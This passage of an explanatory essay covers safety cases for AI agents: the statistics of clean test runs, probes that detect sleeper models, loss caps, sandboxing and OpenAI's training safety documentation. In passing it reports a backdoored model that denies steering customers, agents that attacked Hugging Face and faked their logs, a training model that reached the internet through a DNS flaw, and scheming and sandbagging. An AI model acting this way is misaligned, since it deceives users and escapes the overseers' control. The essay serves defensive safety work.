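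For deferred actions, the value of internal evidence depends on when the auditor looks. An agent that plans to destroy the archive may represent that plan internally when it moves the files, and a probe could catch it then. A sleeper model may not represent any such plan until its trigger occurs. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues as a sign that probes can catch sleeper agents, and their own experiment shows how much the trigger can matter. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but it behaved normally with customers on the free tier.

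| Customer named in the instructions | AUROC for false denials | Share of false denials caught, with 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 99.7% | 94% |
| Free tier | 75% | 2% |

Catching 2% of the lies with a 2% false-alarm rate is no better than flagging denials at random. The researchers suggest that the version of the model that serves free users in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal, so its denial would not be a lie for a probe to detect. The company should therefore keep its probes running while the agent works, because the model's harmful side may have been inactive when the probes found nothing before deployment.

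## What may a safety case claim when every interface looks clean?

Probes that find nothing before deployment leave the invoicing company in much the same position as a clean log. The company has looked for trouble and found none, and now it has to explain in writing why its agent is safe enough to use. An engineer in a hurry might write this:

- Claim: the company has the agent's hazards under control.
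- Argument: a HAZOP team applied every guideword to every interface, and any hazard would appear at an interface as a deviation.
- Evidence: the finished worksheet, and the logs of 3,000 test tickets in which no check found a deviation.

A safety case can have good evidence but a faulty argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Without an argument linking the evidence to the claim, a reviewer can't see what the developer has assumed.

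The engineer's argument has three gaps:

1. The worksheet is complete only for the nodes and design intents that the team chose. If nobody made the build system a node, no guideword will find a fault there.
2. A check judges only what it can observe at its interface. It can read an approved phrase but not the secret that the choice of phrase gives away.
3. The absence of alarms counts in the agent's favour only as far as the hazard would have raised one.

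Developers do run into the first of these problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, once staff began to use it, showed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures, started monitoring whole runs, and then restored limited access. The invoicing company can likewise add a node whenever it finds one missing, but it still won't know how much evidence its 3,000 clean tickets provide.

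### What a clean test campaign is worth

Let $p$ be the probability, before any testing, that the agent has a certain hazard. Let $d$ be the probability that the test campaign would expose the hazard if the agent had it. If the checks never raise a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the hazard is there after a clean campaign:

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

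With $p = 5\%$, the result depends heavily on $d$:

| Chance that the campaign would expose the hazard | Chance of the hazard after a clean campaign |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 0% | 5% |

The same 3,000 clean tickets can therefore cut the risk about tenfold or leave it unchanged, depending on $d$. The value of $d$ is probably close to 100% for an agent that tends to edit the wrong file, but it is zero for a sleeper model whose trigger appears in none of the tickets.

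More tests help only if they could expose the hazard. Suppose the 5% consists of a 2.5% chance that the agent plants a fault in one ticket out of 100, which the tests would catch, and a 2.5% chance that it is waiting for a trigger that no test contains. A thousand clean tickets would nearly rule out the first possibility and reduce the total to about 2.6%, but a million more would leave it at about 2.6% because none of them would contain the trigger.

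The company can estimate $d$ by deliberately creating the hazard. If it trains 20 versions of the agent to sabotage code and the campaign exposes 18 of them, $d$ is roughly 90% for sabotage of that kind. It may be much lower for subtler sabotage that the company did not think to train.

An outside assessment at OpenAI may produce evidence of this sort. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, spend four months inside the company with a team of six. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims:

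- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions,
- strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion,
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and
- the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claims about evaluations and internal use are both that no alarm was raised. How much evidence they provide depends on the last claim, about $d$. The claim about training instead bears on $p$, the probability before testing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

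### What 3,000 clean runs can bound

The company may also want to know how often something goes wrong. If a detectable deviation occurs in a share $r$ of runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

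After 3,000 runs with no detected deviations, the company can use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the rate of detectable deviations is at most about 0.1% per run.

At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 tickets a year could still produce ten detectable deviations a year. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional safety engineering may set targets of at most one unsafe failure in a million operations. To support such a target with clean runs alone, the company would need about three million of them.

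The word "detectable" matters even more. If the checks recognise only a tenth of harmful events, the bound on all harmful events rises to 1%. If they recognise none, there is no bound, however long the company runs the agent.

The runs must also be independent and resemble real work. If the 3,000 tickets are 30 tickets repeated 100 times, the true bound could be closer to 10%. If the agent recognises tests and behaves differently in real use, the calculation doesn't apply there.

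### A claim that the evidence supports

The engineer can now write a better version:

- Scope: the current model with its current tools and permissions, working on ordinary billing tickets.
- Claim: deviations that the checks can recognise occur in at most 0.1% of runs, with 95% confidence.
- Assumptions: the logs are accurate, the test tickets are independent and resemble real ones, and the agent treats a test ticket as it would a real one.
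- Remainder: hidden messages, sandbagging, sabotaged code, deferred actions, and anything the team has not thought of.

This claim is much weaker than the original, but a reviewer can see where to challenge it. For example, the accuracy of the logs needs its own evidence, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had found a way to run one command while the log showed another. The claim also expires when the company upgrades the model, and the count of clean runs must then restart from zero.

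Residual risk is what remains after safety engineers have removed or reduced the hazards they can. Feakins and colleagues say that a developer should document what it did about each residual risk, and that a named risk owner should decide whether to accept the risk or spend more on reducing it. A hazard log records these decisions. The invoicing company could copy the four worksheet rows for which it has no check straight into such a log.

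British safety regulation requires a company to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that further measures would cost grossly more than their benefit is worth. This test is hard to apply to sabotage by an agent because nobody knows how likely sabotage is. The company can still reduce the risk by limiting how much it could lose.

### Limits that hold whatever the agent intends

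Suppose the company bills \$2 million a month and never means to give a discount of more than 2%. If its payment system rejects any larger discount, and the agent can't change that system, then discounts can cost the company at most \$40,000 a month. This limit holds whether the agent is honest, careless or hostile, and it doesn't depend on anyone detecting a problem.

In general, let $L$ be the most that any sequence of actions open to the agent could cost. The expected loss is then at most

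$$p \times L.$$

A clean test campaign can lower only $p$, and sometimes doesn't lower it at all, whereas a limit lowers $L$. The limit also makes ALARP workable, because a company that can lose at most \$40,000 a month on discounts can judge what further protection is worth without knowing the agent's intentions.

A limit covers only the harm it was designed for. The cap on discounts doesn't stop the agent from overcharging customers, for example. The company therefore needs a separate line for each part of the remainder:

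| Hazard | What the company can claim | What supports it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden message | The agent can't tell the contractor about plans to drop it | The agent has no access to those plans | Secrets the agent needs for its work |
| Sandbagging | A low exam score doesn't lead to weaker safeguards | A company rule that ignores the score | How capable the agent really is |
| Sabotaged code | Discounts cost at most \$40,000 a month | A cap outside the agent's reach | Overcharged customers |
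| Deferred action | The company can restore a deleted archive within a day | An offline copy and a monthly test of restoring it | Invoices that were wrong before anyone copied them |

All of these claims depend on the limits working, whatever the agent intends. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its limits by reducing standing privileges (permissions that stay in force when nobody needs them) and removing shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But on 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in the network's DNS settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

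OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains frontier models with no live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and a network perimeter that cuts off the whole cluster. Teams of its strongest models keep testing these barriers by trying to break out. These tests are better evidence than a clean log of ordinary work, because the models are trying to cause the failure and a successful escape is easy to see. But a model that held back during the tests would make the sandbox look stronger than it is.

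OpenAI has also built a stop control into the systems that run its models, so research teams don't each have to write their own. It can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a command, but noticing the problem and deciding to stop takes much longer. In August, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and to have staff pause the activity if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent can delete an archive in seconds, so a company has to restrict irreversible actions in advance.

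Limits of this kind now have fairly broad support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents, which draws on practices at leading developers. The report's ten principles begin with least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions its task requires) and include auditability, runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight.

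The evidence behind the principles is uneven. Some have established tools that work across different systems, while practices for groups of agents and for software that agents obtain from others are still being researched. This is a problem for the invoicing company, whose agent exchanges messages with a contractor's agent. Bengio and colleagues also stress that no single actor can ensure agents' safety, since responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. The company can set its own agent's permissions but has to rely on what the contractor tells it about the other agent.

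### Evidence that the agent can't or won't

Limits never rule out all harm, so the company may want to argue that the agent is unable or unwilling to do the harm that remains possible. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's original plan for such an argument about Claude Opus 4. The plan rested on three largely independent claims: the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, it did not intend any, and the company would notice and intervene in time if it tried.

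None of the pillars was strong enough. Bowman said that without monitoring, current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things". He was fairly convinced that they have no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out that something might occasionally make a model act out of character. Neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer had all the infrastructure needed to intervene in time.

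Anthropic listed nine pathways to catastrophic harm, such as tampering with safety research or stealing the model's own weights. It defended a few dozen small claims and used them to argue that the risk from each pathway was low. The work took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. It also had immediate practical benefits, such as revealing that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered for two or three pathways.

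The nine pathways are meant to be representative, so that ruling them out rules out sabotage more broadly. This is a completeness claim like the one in the HAZOP, and the team revised the list until it was reasonably confident. Anthropic's internal critics and METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, though they disagreed on some details. Bowman calls it a risk report because "safety case" suggests methods backed by decades of failure statistics, which AI safety doesn't have.

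For the invoicing company, evidence of inability would help with some hazards much more than others. Models have been poor at working out a plan inside text about something else, so the company has some reason to think its agent can't. It can't make the same argument about sabotaged code, because an agent that can write a discount function can also write a faulty one. McDermid and colleagues doubt that an inability argument can be strong without a full understanding of the model. Sandbagging weakens the argument further, because the usual evidence for inability is a low score, and a model may score low on purpose.

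Evidence from inside the model can support the remainder by raising $d$. OpenAI runs activation classifiers, which are similar to probes, on every token the monitored models produce. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the sequence of events. Help Net Security reports that this adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. A developer could cite the absence of alarms from such a system in its safety case, but it would have to report how often the system detects deliberately planted sabotage.

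### The dispute over method

Researchers disagree about what a safety case for AI should contain. Marie Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do so. The same year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe. Researchers at AISI and elsewhere have since published sketches of safety cases for particular risks.

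Feakins and colleagues think these sketches use the name "safety case" without following enough of the method. In their view, a sketch typically argues that a system is safe because the developer "cannot find issues" just before deployment. They compare this with aviation, where the argument that an aircraft is safe to fly rests on decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only a small part of it. They want a safety case to begin when development does and continue until the developer retires the system.

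This criticism is right about the engineer's first draft, which relied entirely on finding nothing. It is less fair to the sketches that rely on control measures, because those measures are design decisions too. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system.

The two approaches mostly supply different parts of the same calculation. Tests before deployment help only to the extent that $d$ is high. A record of careful decisions during development is a reason to start with a lower $p$. For example, a developer that removed impossible tasks from training has given its model less practice in cheating. But nobody can yet say how much a change in training lowers the chance of a hidden aim, whereas aircraft engineers know quite well how a thicker wing spar affects the risk of failure.

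Their own example has this problem. They cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo used deliberative alignment, a training method, to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But testers can count only the scheming they recognise. If the training also taught a model to scheme less visibly, the residual risk could be well above 1%.

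McDermid and colleagues, at the University of York, argue that nobody can judge the risk from an AI model without knowing what it is used for. The same is true of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it might injure a frail resident, so it needs limits on its force. In a factory, it mainly endangers maintenance workers, who need a reliable way to switch it off. McDermid and colleagues propose a safety case made of connected modules, one for the general-purpose model, one for any model trained for a specific purpose, and one for the wider system, including redundancy, monitoring and human oversight. An ethical argument above these weighs the benefits and risks for the people affected. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), where BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", is also from the York group and takes the same whole-system approach.

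The whole-system approach suits hazards that appear nominal at every interface. The company can put its cap on discounts and its offline archive in the system module, where they support the safety case even if the module about the model is weak. McDermid and colleagues also want to extend HAZOP by using known problems with AI models, such as reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way), as classes of deviation to interpret in each setting. They admit that this is speculative, because it is harder to say what a general-purpose model is deviating from.

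A safety case that relies on an AI adviser is especially doubtful. If the adviser and the agent learned from the same data, they may share blind spots, and one weakness could make both fail. The same problem limits the value of voting among programs written by copies of one model.

Two papers by York researchers, both co-authored by Ibrahim Habli, differ on the sketches' idea that a red team should write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case. McDermid and colleagues thought this might have considerable merit. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were invented to replace safety cases.

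### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI moved some way towards what its critics had asked for with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

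The documentation should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines do not apply to internal or external deployment. The guidelines therefore cover an earlier stage than most of the sketches, but not yet a system's whole life cycle.

A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process should work:

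1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
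5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every run it affects.

The automatic pause only partly addresses what went wrong in June, when staff received an alarm and let the run continue. They responded to that alarm, so a rule about unanswered alerts would not have stopped them. The dissent is more promising for hazards that leave no trace, because its writer must explain how the model could be dangerous even though the evidence looks clean.

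OpenAI also wants tamper-proof storage for its agents' transcripts. This would prevent anyone from editing a record later, but would also preserve any false entry an agent had created.

A later proposal from OpenAI would have companies show adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. For the first level, it suggests criteria focused on how well people can monitor the models. This is a sensible place to start, because a clean record is weak evidence of safety if monitors would miss the misbehaviour. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the levels. It would also measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that this measure is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

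The September guidelines include an item called "Residual risk completeness". In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks fully implementing the guidelines would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but worries about relying on a list of risks. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons.

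His worry about lists also applies to the invoicing company's remainder, because there are no test results for its last entry, "anything the team has not thought of". The cap on discounts would still hold against a fault nobody has imagined, provided the fault can't change the payment system.
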